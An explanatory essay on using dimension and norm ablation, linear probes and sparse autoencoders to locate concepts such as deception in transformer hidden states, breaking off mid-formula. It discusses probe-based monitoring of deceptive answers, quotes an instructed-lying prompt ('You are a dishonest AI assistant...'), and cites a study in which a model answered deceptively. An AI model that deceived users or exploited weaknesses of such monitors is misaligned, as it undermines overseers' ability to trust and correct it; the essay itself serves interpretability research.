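# Dimension and norm ablation as tests of where transformers store concepts

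## What it means to locate a concept in a hidden state

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, converts text into long lists of numbers, called vectors, and computes its output from them. Whatever the output depends on (the grammar of the sentence, its topic, perhaps whether the coming answer is a lie) must leave some trace in those vectors. One way to look for that trace is ablation, in which a researcher deletes or scrambles part of a vector and measures what is lost. Dimension ablation targets individual numbers in the vector, while norm ablation targets the vector's length.

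Where a model stores information about deception affects how easily developers can monitor or remove it. If a few known numbers tracked whether a model was answering deceptively, a developer could watch them while the model was in use, or remove them and see whether the deception stopped. If the information is instead spread across thousands of numbers that also encode other things, a monitor has to read the whole vector, and removal may damage unrelated abilities.

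### How a transformer builds a hidden state

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Neither replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, so that in the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the vector after layer ℓ is

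h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the vector after the attention update. (The equation leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) The vector h_ℓ is the token's hidden state at layer ℓ. The running sum is the residual stream, a name that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, preferred because it stresses this additive build-up. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Finding a concept at layer 20 therefore leaves open where the model computed it; layer 5 may have put it there.

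BERT, an early transformer from Google, has 12 layers, so a 20-token sentence produces 240 hidden states to choose from, each a vector of 768 numbers. Studies of deception often use the vector at the last token before the answer, because attention can bring information from every earlier token into it.

### Dimensions, directions and norms

A simplified hidden state with two numbers, h = (3, 4), has two dimensions, one for each number. Its norm is the vector's length, the square root of the summed squares: √(3² + 4²) = 5.

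"Direction" has two related meanings. The first is a vector's orientation regardless of its length, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same direction although their norms are 5 and 10. The second is a weighted combination of dimensions. For example, the weights (1, −1) give the first coordinate minus the second, which for h is −1. A single dimension is the special case where all the weight is on one coordinate.

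Each part of a hidden state h needs its own kind of ablation. Suppose h is (3, 4). Rescaling it to a random length, say to (6, 8), keeps the orientation and destroys any information in the norm. Replacing it with noise of the same length, say (5, 0), keeps the norm and destroys any information in the orientation. Removing a direction means subtracting the vector's component along it. Removing the direction (1, 1) from h leaves (−0.5, 0.5), which changes both dimensions.

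Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, treat the dimension values and the norm as two separate "containers" of information, and require that noise applied to one leave the other intact. Deleting a dimension fails this requirement because it can also change the norm. For example, if h = (3, 4), deleting the first coordinate leaves (4) and reduces the norm from 5 to 4.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

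To find out whether a vector carries a concept, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from hidden states. The common linear version multiplies each dimension by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. For example, in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on 5,000 examples per layer to predict whether a model was about to answer "True" or "False", then tested them on another 5,000. A linear probe's learned weights define a direction, and nothing in the training pushes that direction to align with a single dimension.

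Accuracy can overstate how well a probe works when one label is common. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a probe for named entities on BERT that reached 93.5% accuracy, but always guessing the most common label would have scored 86%. Many studies therefore use AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe for deception gives two deceptive answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers 0.6 and 0.1. The deceptive answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0, regardless of how common each label is.

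A probe needs labels. A sparse autoencoder does without them: it is a second network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. An encoder turns h into a list z of feature strengths, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ by adding up the features' directions in those strengths. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues describe, training minimises

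‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. The dictionary is usually much larger than the hidden state; the one that Long and colleagues used for the model Gemma-2-9B has 16,384 features at each layer. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the text that activates it most. The features are directions, so an autoencoder can turn up a tidy "deception feature" that involves every dimension of the hidden state.

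### Three claims in one sentence

"The model stores deception in these dimensions" can mean three different things, and each needs its own experiment.

1. A probe can predict the concept from this part of the hidden state. To test this, train a probe and score it on examples outside its training set.
2. A probe cannot predict the concept without this part. To test this, alter the stored vectors, train a new probe on what remains, and compare the scores.
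3. The model's behaviour depends on this part. To test this, alter the vector while the model runs, let the later layers compute from the altered version, and see what comes out.

The claim that a concept is readable from a hidden state is the easiest to establish and the weakest. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that the probe is a separate model, so its success shows that the information is present but doesn't guarantee that the original network uses it. The network may not even have learned that information. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to extract digits of numbers written in other bases, and found that probes could recover several intermediate quantities from the same networks before training, in some cases nearly as well as afterwards.

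Elazar and colleagues ran all three tests on BERT's final hidden states. One of their probes predicted with 85% accuracy whether a word starts a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label. They removed the directions the probe used, then repeatedly trained a new probe and removed its directions until no linear probe could beat that baseline. This took 36 directions, so removing only the first probe's directions would have left much of the information in place. They then passed the stripped vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer, whose accuracy went from 94.0% to 94.2%. The information about phrases was readable, and it had an identifiable site in the sense that removing 36 directions eliminated it, but word prediction did not depend on it at that point in the network.

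By contrast, removing coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) took 264 directions and cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. Without that random control, the drop would have been much harder to interpret, because any large edit can do harm. The removal method also does some harm of its own. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) found that two newer methods remove the target information with less random change to the rest of the vector.

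Studies have repeatedly found a gap between what can be read from a hidden state and what the model uses. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets. Nesting depth could be read from the hidden states (predicted and true depth correlated at 0.67 on the harder versions of the task), but removing the depth direction there did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points. Depth may still matter, since further interventions suggested that it helps steer attention. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied instructed lying and found only a weak overlap between the features that a truth probe weights most and those that most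 affect the model's answer.

Darade and Thorat's digit task shows how an experiment can identify the information a model uses. The model is given a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and must return the digit at that position. For 255 in base 16, the digit at position 0 is 15. Probes could recover the quotient N/B^D almost perfectly from the hidden state at the token for D, but the output positions used only D from that token. Darade and Thorat showed this by replacing what the output positions received from the token with the corresponding signal from a different prompt. When the two prompts differed only in N or only in B, the answer never changed. When they differed only in D, the model gave the other prompt's answer 99.8% of the time.

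### Frozen and retrained probes

After an ablation, a researcher can apply the old probe with its weights frozen or train a new one, and the two scores can be very different. In an image recognition example from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in each picture. The accuracy of a classifier trained on intact pictures fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but one trained from scratch on the damaged pictures reached 63.5%. Most of the useful information had survived, and the frozen classifier failed because it had not been trained on pictures like these.

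Suppose two dimensions of a hidden state carry identical copies of a concept, and a probe puts all its weight on the first. If the first dimension is set to zero, the probe becomes useless unless it is retrained. A retrained probe moves its weight to the second dimension and scores as well as before. The score without retraining shows how much that particular probe relied on the removed part, while the score after retraining shows whether the rest of the hidden state still carries the concept in a form that some classifier of that type can use.

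A frozen probe can also fail when the deleted dimensions held no information about the label. Hooker and colleagues built an artificial dataset with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label, and deleted the other 12 first. The frozen linear model got worse quickly, while the retrained one did not get worse until they began deleting the informative inputs. This happened because all 16 inputs shared a source of noise, and a linear model can use the uninformative inputs to cancel the noise in the informative ones.

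Retraining has the opposite weakness, in that it can make an important part look dispensable. The new classifier can use any remaining copies of the information, including ones the original did not use. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) traces unexpectedly high scores after retraining to this kind of leftover information. If a retrained probe still does well, then the concept can also be read from outside the deleted dimensions, but this is very little evidence about whether the model was using those dimensions.

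Like the frozen probe, the later layers of a running model are not retrained on edited vectors, so a drop in performance may mean only that the edit produced a vector unlike any they processed in training. This is why Elazar and colleagues needed random removals for comparison, and why Darade and Thorat swapped in signals from real prompts as well as deleting signals.

### Local and distributed codes

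How informative these tests can be depends on how the model represents a concept. In a local code, a single dimension carries the concept. For example, two deceptive answers might have the hidden states (1, 4) and (1, 2), and two honest ones (0, 4) and (0, 2). The first dimension separates the deceptive answers from the honest ones perfectly and the second contributes nothing, so deleting the first removes the concept.

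Now let the deceptive answers be (5, 4) and (3, 2), and the honest ones (4, 5) and (2, 3). Either dimension alone gives an AUROC of 0.75. The first dimension minus the second gives 1.0, since it is always +1 for deception and −1 for honesty. This is a distributed code, in which neither dimension holds the concept alone. The sum of the two dimensions is 9 or 5 regardless of honesty, so it could represent another concept, such as the topic. Deleting either dimension damages both concepts but removes neither completely. In a hidden state with hundreds of dimensions, the loss from deleting any one of them can be too small to notice. The architecture also gives little reason to expect the local arrangement, since, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole residual stream and the matrices that act on it would not change the model's behaviour.

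### What "deception" means in these experiments

Most relevant studies treat an answer as deceptive if the model gives it under an instruction to lie. Long and colleagues showed models simple factual statements, such as "Tokyo is in Japan", and asked for "True" or "False". The truthful prompt told the model that it was an honest assistant and should assess the statement correctly. The deceptive prompt began "You are a dishonest AI assistant and must always be deceptive" and asked for an incorrect assessment. A neutral prompt mentioned neither honesty nor deception.

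Labeling hidden states by whether the prompt asked for truthful or deceptive answers gives clean labels and thousands of examples, but the labels describe the instruction, and models differ in how well they follow it. On plain affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B was correct 97% of the time under the truthful prompt and 10% under the deceptive one. Mistral-7B was correct 96% and 92% of the time, so most of its "deceptive" answers were true. A probe can also tell the two prompts apart by detecting their wording, because the last token's hidden state can carry information from everything before it, including the word "dishonest".

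A model that misleads someone for its own ends, without being told to lie, is closer to what people worry about, but examples are harder to collect. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) partly addressed this by testing probes on more realistic scenarios in which Llama-3.3-70B responded deceptively. One recurring error was that the probe fired when the model honestly confessed to an earlier deception, which suggests it was partly detecting text about deception.

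## Deleting dimensions from stored hidden states

The simplest kind of ablation works on saved vectors. A researcher runs the model once over a set of labelled texts, stores a vector for each, and does the rest without the model:

1. Train a probe on the full vectors and score it on held-out examples.
2. Choose some dimensions and delete them from every vector, in the training and test data alike. Deleting half of BERT's 768 dimensions leaves lists of 384 numbers.
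3. Train a new probe on the shortened vectors and score it on the same held-out examples.
4. Compare the two scores with each other and with the score of a probe that has nothing to learn from.

The shortened vectors never go back into the model, so the comparison only concerns what a probe can read.

Two studies that build on Klubička and Kelleher's noise method, one about idioms and one about word meanings, follow this procedure. Their baselines for step 4 are random guesses and a probe trained on random vectors, which can learn only how common each label is. Probes start from random weights, so training on the same data can give slightly different scores. Both studies therefore trained and scored each version 50 times and averaged the AUROC.

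### Idioms: a score that rose after deletion

Klubička, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2023), in *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things*, looked for the difference between idiomatic and literal uses of a phrase, such as "blow the whistle" meaning to expose wrongdoing or to blow an actual whistle. Their dataset has 1,205 English sentences, 749 idiomatic and 456 literal, built around 28 such expressions. They represented each sentence by the average of BERT's final-layer word vectors and, for comparison, by the average of its vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same 300-number vector in every context. They trained the probe on 21 expressions and tested it on the other seven, so that it could not score well by learning which phrases are usually idiomatic.

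Tests with noise had already suggested that the information was in the dimensions and not in the norm, so the researchers expected that deleting half the dimensions would hurt, whichever half they chose. They ran the experiment with a fixed set of seven test expressions and again with seven chosen at random in each run. The AUROCs were:

| Deleted | BERT, fixed | BERT, random | GloVe, fixed | GloVe, random |
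|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.841 | 0.852 | 0.749 | 0.772 |
| First half | 0.867 | 0.858 | 0.774 | 0.755 |
| Second half | 0.814 | 0.837 | 0.704 | 0.755 |

Deleting the first half of the vector raised BERT's score on the fixed test set. Klubička and colleagues conclude that both models tend to store idiom information in the first half, and that the second half is detrimental. But if the row labels are right, their results point the other way, because deleting the first half leaves the second, which scores higher alone than the whole vector. Either the labels or the conclusion must be reversed, and we can't tell which from the published numbers. In both cases, the worse half alone reaches 0.814, so both halves of BERT's vector carry a good deal of information about idioms.

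The results depend heavily on which idioms are used for testing. With random test expressions, BERT's gain from deleting the first half of its dimensions shrinks from 0.026 to 0.005, and GloVe's gain becomes a loss. BERT's confidence intervals on the fixed test set are at most ±0.0003 for the three scores above, but they measure only the variation among 50 probes trained and tested on the same sentences, not how the scores would change with seven other idioms.

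It is also unclear why the first 384 dimensions of BERT should belong together. In some newer models, the order of the dimensions is meaningful. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) describes Matryoshka Representation Learning, a training method that makes the first part of a vector useful by itself. BERT was not trained this way, so splitting its vector in the middle is arbitrary. Klubička and colleagues compared only the two halves. If random sets of 384 dimensions also gave scores ranging from 0.81 to 0.87, neither half would be special.

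Deleting dimensions can raise a probe's score because the probe has to learn from limited data which inputs to ignore, whereas an ideal classifier would ignore all the useless ones. The probe in the idiom study was a neural network with 100 hidden units. With 768 inputs, it had about 77,000 weights to learn from fewer than 1,205 sentences. Some dimensions will match the labels for the 21 training expressions by chance and fail on the other seven. Deleting half the inputs removes about half the weights and many of these chance matches.

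Overfitting of this kind probably best explains the rise, although the study did not test it directly. Repeating the deletion on more data or with a simpler probe would help check this, since the gain should then shrink. Klubička and colleagues themselves suspect the dataset, which is about a hundred times smaller than established probing datasets, doesn't control for sentence length, and seems to contain some wrong labels.

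Extra dimensions can also hurt a detector that has no weights to fit. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) describes one that detects harmful prompts by measuring the angle between hidden states. Its AUROC was highest with only ten dimensions kept, about 1% of the vector, and fell steadily as more were added. These dimensions were principal components, the directions along which ordinary prompts vary most, rather than raw coordinates. The detector can't learn to give irrelevant components less weight, so they dilute the signal.

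### Hypernyms: either half will do

A larger study avoids most of the overfitting problem. In *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information*, Klubička and Kelleher (2023) joined the vectors of two words end to end, giving 600 numbers, and trained a probe to predict which word was the hypernym, or more general term ("direction" is a hypernym of "north"). They had 443,494 training examples and 50,000 test examples. Each pair appeared in both orders, so the two labels were equally common.

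With GloVe, the full vectors gave an AUROC of 0.933. Deleting the first half of each word's vector reduced this to 0.912, and deleting the second half reduced it to 0.918. With word2vec, which also assigns one vector per word, deleting either half reduced the AUROC from 0.916 to 0.893. Klubička and Kelleher infer that the dimensions are redundant and that each half carries more than half of the information the task requires.

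They also ran a control in which they deleted one of the two words entirely. This leaves 300 numbers, as many as two half-vectors, so the number of inputs doesn't distort the comparison. The probe's AUROC dropped to 0.852, but it should have dropped to 0.5 if the probe worked only by comparing the words. Most words in WordNet, the dictionary-like hierarchy that supplied the pairs, sit near the bottom and are rarely the general term, so a probe can make a good guess from one word. The probe may also have seen some of the individual test words in training, since only the pairs had to be new.

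The control supports the study's main claim. The probe did better by 0.06 or more with both words at half their dimensions than with one word's full vector, so it must have been using both words. But the control also shows that a probe can get about four fifths of the full vector's advantage over chance without comparing the words. Much of the information that survives the deletion of half the dimensions may be about how general each word is, rather than how the two words are related.

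### Redundant copies and noise that cancels

Small artificial examples show why a deletion score is hard to read. Suppose the signal s is +1 for deceptive answers and −1 for honest ones, and a dimension records s plus bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ. A deceptive and an honest answer then differ by 2 on average, and the noise in that difference has standard deviation σ√2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

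AUROC = Φ(2 / (σ√2)) = Φ(√2 / σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With σ = 1 this is 0.92.

If two dimensions hold identical copies of this value, including its noise, a retrained probe scores 0.92 with either one or both. Deleting one dimension at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, but deleting both lowers the score to 0.5.

If each copy has its own independent noise, the probe can average the two and reach an AUROC of 0.98. Deleting one lowers the score only to 0.92, even though the two dimensions contribute equal and separate evidence. A small drop is therefore weaker evidence of redundancy than it looks, because AUROC has little room to rise near the top of its scale. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, if the two GloVe halves held equal and separate evidence, deleting one would have lowered the score from 0.933 to about 0.855.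 It fell only to 0.912 or 0.918, so the halves do seem to overlap.

In the opposite case, deletion causes a large drop although the deleted dimension says nothing about the label. Let x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where n is the same noise in both and has a standard deviation of 3. If n happens to be 4, a deceptive answer gives (5, 4) and an honest one gives (3, 4). Subtracting x₂ from x₁ always recovers s exactly, so a linear probe with weights (1, −1) has an AUROC of 1.0. The results for each deletion are:

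| Dimensions kept | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 1.0 |
| x₁ only | 0.68 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 |

Deleting x₂ lowers the probe's score by 0.32, and retraining the probe cannot reverse the drop because no other dimension records the noise. In a real hidden state, x₂ could track something like sentence length, which helps only because sentence length also affects x₁. A researcher who looked only at the drop would wrongly conclude that x₂ stores part of the concept. Scoring a probe on the deleted dimensions alone reveals the error in this example, because that probe scores 0.5. However, it would also score 0.5 if the label depended on a combination of deleted and remaining dimensions.

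### Ranking the dimensions

Cutting a vector in half can't locate a concept stored in 20 scattered dimensions. That requires searching through possible sets of dimensions, and there are more than 10⁶⁰ ways to choose 35 dimensions out of 768. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) used a greedy search, which starts with the single dimension that best predicts the label and repeatedly adds whichever dimension improves the prediction most. Even this would require training about 38,000 probes to select 50 dimensions for a single grammatical property.

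Their solution was a probe that needs training only once. For each label v, such as past or present tense, it estimates the average vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the dimensions vary together. It treats the vectors with that label as a multidimensional bell curve,

p(h | v) = N(h; μ_v, Σ_v),

and gives the most probability to the label whose curve, weighted by how common the label is, best fits the vector. To get the probe for a smaller set of dimensions, one simply drops the other entries from μ and the other rows and columns from Σ. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022), a later paper on the same problem, notes that retraining for every combination would give the tightest estimate of the information but is infeasible.

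Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied this to grammatical properties such as tense, number and case in 36 languages. They fitted the probe on one part of the data, chose dimensions on another and evaluated the chosen dimensions on a third. On average, about 35 of BERT's 768 dimensions were enough to encode a property, compared with about 10 dimensions of fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. A probe using 50 dimensions was about as accurate as one using the full vector. For English, two BERT dimensions largely separated past from present tense.

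These figures come from keeping some dimensions and deleting the rest, so they show that 35 dimensions are sufficient. Deleting those 35 might not remove the property. If BERT holds several copies of the information, another 35 dimensions might work almost as well.

The scores in this study also began to fall after a certain number of dimensions, as in the idiom study. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues point out that adding a dimension can never reduce the true amount of information, but it can reduce the estimate, either because the probe overfits or because the data don't follow a bell curve. They therefore reported, for each set of dimensions, the best score of any smaller set within it. This is reasonable for estimating how much information is present, but it would hide the kind of rise after deletion that puzzled Klubička and colleagues.

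Ranking dimensions by a probe's weights takes less computation. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, joined 13 layers of BERT into one vector of 9,984 numbers, trained a linear probe on it, and ranked the dimensions by the size of their weights. To check the ranking, they set all but a fifth of the probe's inputs to zero, without retraining it. On part-of-speech tagging, the probe's accuracy was 96.0% with all the inputs, 90.2% with the top fifth, 28.5% with a random fifth and 16.9% with the bottom fifth. On a harder task, labeling each word with its detailed syntactic role, accuracy was 75.1% with the top fifth and 71.1% with a random fifth. The small gap suggests that the information for this task is spread across many dimensions.

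After retraining, a new probe reached 95.9% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging with only 400 dimensions, far fewer than the top fifth that had given the old probe 90.2%. The number of dimensions a task needs also depends on how much loss of accuracy the researcher accepts. For the syntactic task, Durrani and colleagues needed 1,500 dimensions to come within half a percentage point of full accuracy, but only 698 to come within two points.

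They also measured how easily the probe could memorise. In a control task, they gave each word a random label, which a probe can learn only by remembering individual words. The gap between real and control accuracy on part-of-speech tagging grew from 14 points with all of BERT's dimensions to 32 points with the best 400. The smaller probe tagged parts of speech nearly as accurately and memorised much less, which supports overfitting as a reason shorter vectors can do better.

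Ranking by weights can underrate redundant dimensions. If two dimensions are identical, a penalty on squared weights makes the probe split its weight between them, and each can end up ranked below a less informative dimension that has no copy. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues expected their performance-based search to be more robust for this reason, but a greedy search can miss the best combination of dimensions. Suppose the noise-cancelling pair x₁ and x₂ is joined by a dimension x₃ that records s with independent noise of standard deviation 2. By itself x₃ has an AUROC of 0.76, so the search selects it first. It then adds x₁, for a combined score of about 0.80. The pair x₁ and x₂ scores 1.0, but the search can't find it because neither is the best dimension individually.

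Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, identified a more general problem. Researchers usually evaluate a ranking of dimensions with the same probe that produced it, so a high score may reflect a good probe rather than a good ranking. To separate the two, they took rankings from the bell-curve probe, a linear probe, and a method that uses no probe and ranks each dimension by how much its average differs between labels. They tested both probes on each ranking, its reverse, and a random ranking, for 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer in a multilingual version of BERT.

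In almost half of the combinations, every ranking did better than random and random did better than every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In most of the rest, one probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its own top-ranked dimensions. Sometimes this was because the bell-curve probe was memorising words, and sometimes because it fitted the data badly and the linear probe did better. With small sets of dimensions, the linear probe did better with the bell-curve probe's ranking than with its own.

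Within a single probe, the rankings were informative: top-ranked dimensions usually did better than random ones, which did better than bottom-ranked ones. Antverg and Belinkov also found that, under their simple averaging method, grammatical number in Spanish and in French shared 70 of their top 100 dimensions in a middle layer, compared with 13 expected by chance, which is hard to explain as an accident of one dataset. But the averaging method would rank x₂ from the noise-cancelling example last, because its average is the same for both labels. The rankings that were best for probing were also not the best at identifying dimensions the model uses.

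### Deleting half the dimensions at random

If a concept depended on a few particular dimensions, deleting a random half of the vector should often destroy it. *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact* (Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six models that turn a text into a single vector. The tests covered 12 classification tasks and 14 retrieval tasks, which use the vectors to find relevant documents. With half the dimensions gone, the vectors kept about 95% of their performance in classification and 90% in retrieval. The researchers drew ten random selections for each number of dimensions removed, and the results hardly varied between them.

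This result does not always hold. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, kept only the first dimensions of each vector. Embeddings from models that take an instruction along with the text could lose most of their dimensions with little effect on classification, but retrieval and similarity judgements got steadily worse. E5-large, by contrast, lost about 13 points when they cut its vectors from 1,024 dimensions to 128. Sorting texts into a few groups can tolerate more deletion than tasks that depend on fine distinctions between texts.

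Takeshita and colleagues also tested whether redundancy, meaning strong correlations between the dimensions, could explain the result. They compared versions of two models saved at different stages of training, as the correlations weakened. Performance with the full vectors improved, but the share of it that remained after deletion stayed about the same. They also ruled out two other explanations, that the vectors all point in similar directions and that a few dimensions with extreme values account for most of the performance.

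Takeshita and colleagues next deleted one dimension at a time. In E5-large, 430 of the 1,024 dimensions were "degrading", meaning that average classification performance improved slightly without them. They suggest that a random deletion does little harm because it removes helpful and harmful dimensions together. This may be part of the answer, but removing any one dimension of E5-large changed a score of about 0.714 by less than 0.001. With effects this small, some of the 430 could be harmful only on these datasets, although many degrading dimensions were shared between tasks. We also learn little from single deletions about the effect of deleting 512 dimensions at once, as the example of the identical copies shows.

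Deleting half the dimensions without much loss would therefore be an unremarkable result for a concept like deception. Many properties of text survive such deletion, and the result would not distinguish a concept spread evenly over the vector from one with a few dozen scattered copies.

### Controls for a deletion study

As with removing directions, deleting 100 chosen dimensions needs to be compared with deleting 100 random ones, repeated over many draws. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a similar comparison for directions rather than single coordinates in Pythia-160M, a small language model with 768 dimensions. Erasing 256 directions that probes had found caused a relative drop of 0.92 on a bracket-matching task, but erasing 256 random directions caused a drop of 0.42. On a parity task the drops were 0.71 and 0.02, so most of the damage on that task was specific to the directions the probes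 had found.

The compared vectors should also have the same number of dimensions. A probe with 768 inputs can learn more than one with 384, but it can also memorise more, so comparing them mixes these two effects with the value of the deleted information. Comparing one set of 384 dimensions with other sets of 384 avoids this, as does the hypernym study's comparison of two half-words with one whole word. Replacing the deleted dimensions with random numbers also keeps the number of inputs constant.

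Researchers must choose the dimensions on one set of data and score them on another. Suppose 200 sets of dimensions are equally good, but their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the 200 will beat the average by about 0.027, roughly the size of BERT's gain in the idiom study, and the advantage will disappear on new data. The idiom study compared only two halves, so this does not explain its gain. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoided the problem with their three-way split.

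The training and test sets also must not share anything the probe might memorise. The idiom study used different expressions in each set. A deception study would need to test on new factual statements and on instructions to lie that are worded differently from those used in training.

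## Why a concept need not line up with single dimensions

Even a well-controlled deletion test depends on the coordinate axes used to represent the hidden states. Rotating the axes doesn't affect how well the best linear probe performs, but it can change the result of every deletion.

### The rotation argument

A rotation turns every vector in a dataset in the same way, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them. If R is the matrix of the rotation, each hidden state h becomes Rh. A linear probe scores an example by computing w·h and adding a constant. Rotating the weights as well gives

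(Rw)·(Rh) = w·h,

so the rotated probe gives every example the same score as before. This also holds if training penalises the sum of the squared weights, which a rotation preserves. It fails if training penalises the sum of their absolute values, because that penalty favours probes that use few dimensions.

Take the local code from earlier, in which only the first dimension separated deceptive from honest answers, and rotate it by 45 degrees:

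| | Deceptive | Honest | AUROC, both dimensions | AUROC, first only | AUROC, second only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 4), (1, 2) | (0, 4), (0, 2) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Rotated | (3.5, 2.1), (2.1, 0.7) | (2.8, 2.8), (1.4, 1.4) | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A researcher who deleted dimensions one at a time would conclude that the first dimension holds the concept in the original vectors, but that the two dimensions share it in the rotated ones. Both datasets contain the same information, and a linear probe can recover the concept equally well from either.

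The model itself can also be rotated. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) rotated a transformer with about 200 million parameters by multiplying every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream by a random rotation or its inverse. The model's test loss, about 3.02, barely changed. They had first replaced the usual layer normalisation with a simpler version, because the usual one subtracts the average of the coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. Neither step commutes with an arbitrary rotation (*Directions That Don't Drift*, 2026). With RMSNorm, which only rescales a vector by its length, the symmetry is exact, provided that the same rotation applies to the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix (*ARO*, 2026).

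Two transformers can compute the same function while a deletion test finds a local code in one and a distributed code in the other. The test is informative about a model only if the model's coordinates are privileged, meaning that the architecture or the training treats them differently from a random rotation of them. Some coordinates do seem to be privileged. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found a few with unusually large values and suspect that the cause is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each coordinate. But a coordinate can be privileged for reasons unrelated to a concept such as deception. Tests on the norm don't depend on the choice of coordinates in this way, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length.

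If a model's axes were arbitrary, a typical concept direction would have a component of about 1/√d of its length along each of the d coordinates, or about 0.036 of its length for BERT's 768 dimensions.

### How much of a spread-out signal survives deletion

The effect of deleting dimensions from such a signal can be calculated. Suppose that each of D dimensions shifts by the same amount δ between honest and deceptive answers, and that each has independent bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ. The best probe adds the dimensions up. The two classes' average totals differ by Dδ, while the noise in the total has a standard deviation of σ√D. The separation between the classes, measured in units of noise, is called d′:

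d′ = Dδ / (σ√D) = √D · δ/σ.

Deleting a fraction f of the dimensions leaves (1 − f)D of them, so the separation falls to d′√(1 − f). The AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), the same formula as for the single noisy dimension earlier. The third column of this table gives the results for d′ = 4:

| Share deleted | Left out of 768 | AUROC, independent noise | AUROC, mostly shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 768 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
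| Half | 384 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| 90% | 77 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 8 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

In this example, a probe that used only one of the 768 dimensions would have an AUROC of 0.54. Deleting that dimension would lower the AUROC of a probe on the full vector by about 0.00001. All the dimensions contribute equally, but no test of single dimensions could detect the contribution of any of them.

It is also hard to distinguish this code from a more concentrated one by deleting dimensions at random. Suppose only 35 of the 768 dimensions carry the signal, again in equal shares and with d′ = 4. A random half of the vector will keep between 15 and 20 of them about 70% of the time, which gives an AUROC between 0.968 and 0.984, close to the 0.977 for a signal spread over all 768. If a single dimension carried the signal, the difference would be obvious, because half of the random draws would remove the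 signal completely and the rest would leave it intact.

Text embeddings roughly follow this pattern, with performance declining slowly and then steeply as dimensions are removed. *To MRL or not to MRL* (Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues, 2026) found that embeddings tolerate truncation well unless it is heavy. Some tolerate more truncation than the formula would suggest. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* found that two models' embeddings lost very little classification performance when cut to their first 8 dimensions, 0.2% of the vector. With d′ = 4 and independent noise, the AUROC at that point would be only 0.55. Either the full vectors separate those classes far better than d′ = 4, or the dimensions are not independent.

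### What correlated noise changes

The last column of the table covers the case where 80% of the noise variance in the full probe's score comes from a disturbance that shifts all the dimensions together, and the rest comes from independent noise. Averaging over more dimensions reduces the independent noise but not the shared noise, so most of the 768 dimensions add little, and deleting 90% of them lowers AUROC by only 0.05.

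Correlated noise can also have the opposite effect. Neuroscientists have studied the same problem in populations of neurons, where each neuron plays the role of a dimension. Adapted to two classes, the formula that Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, use is

d′² = Σᵢ |Δ|² cos²θᵢ / λᵢ,

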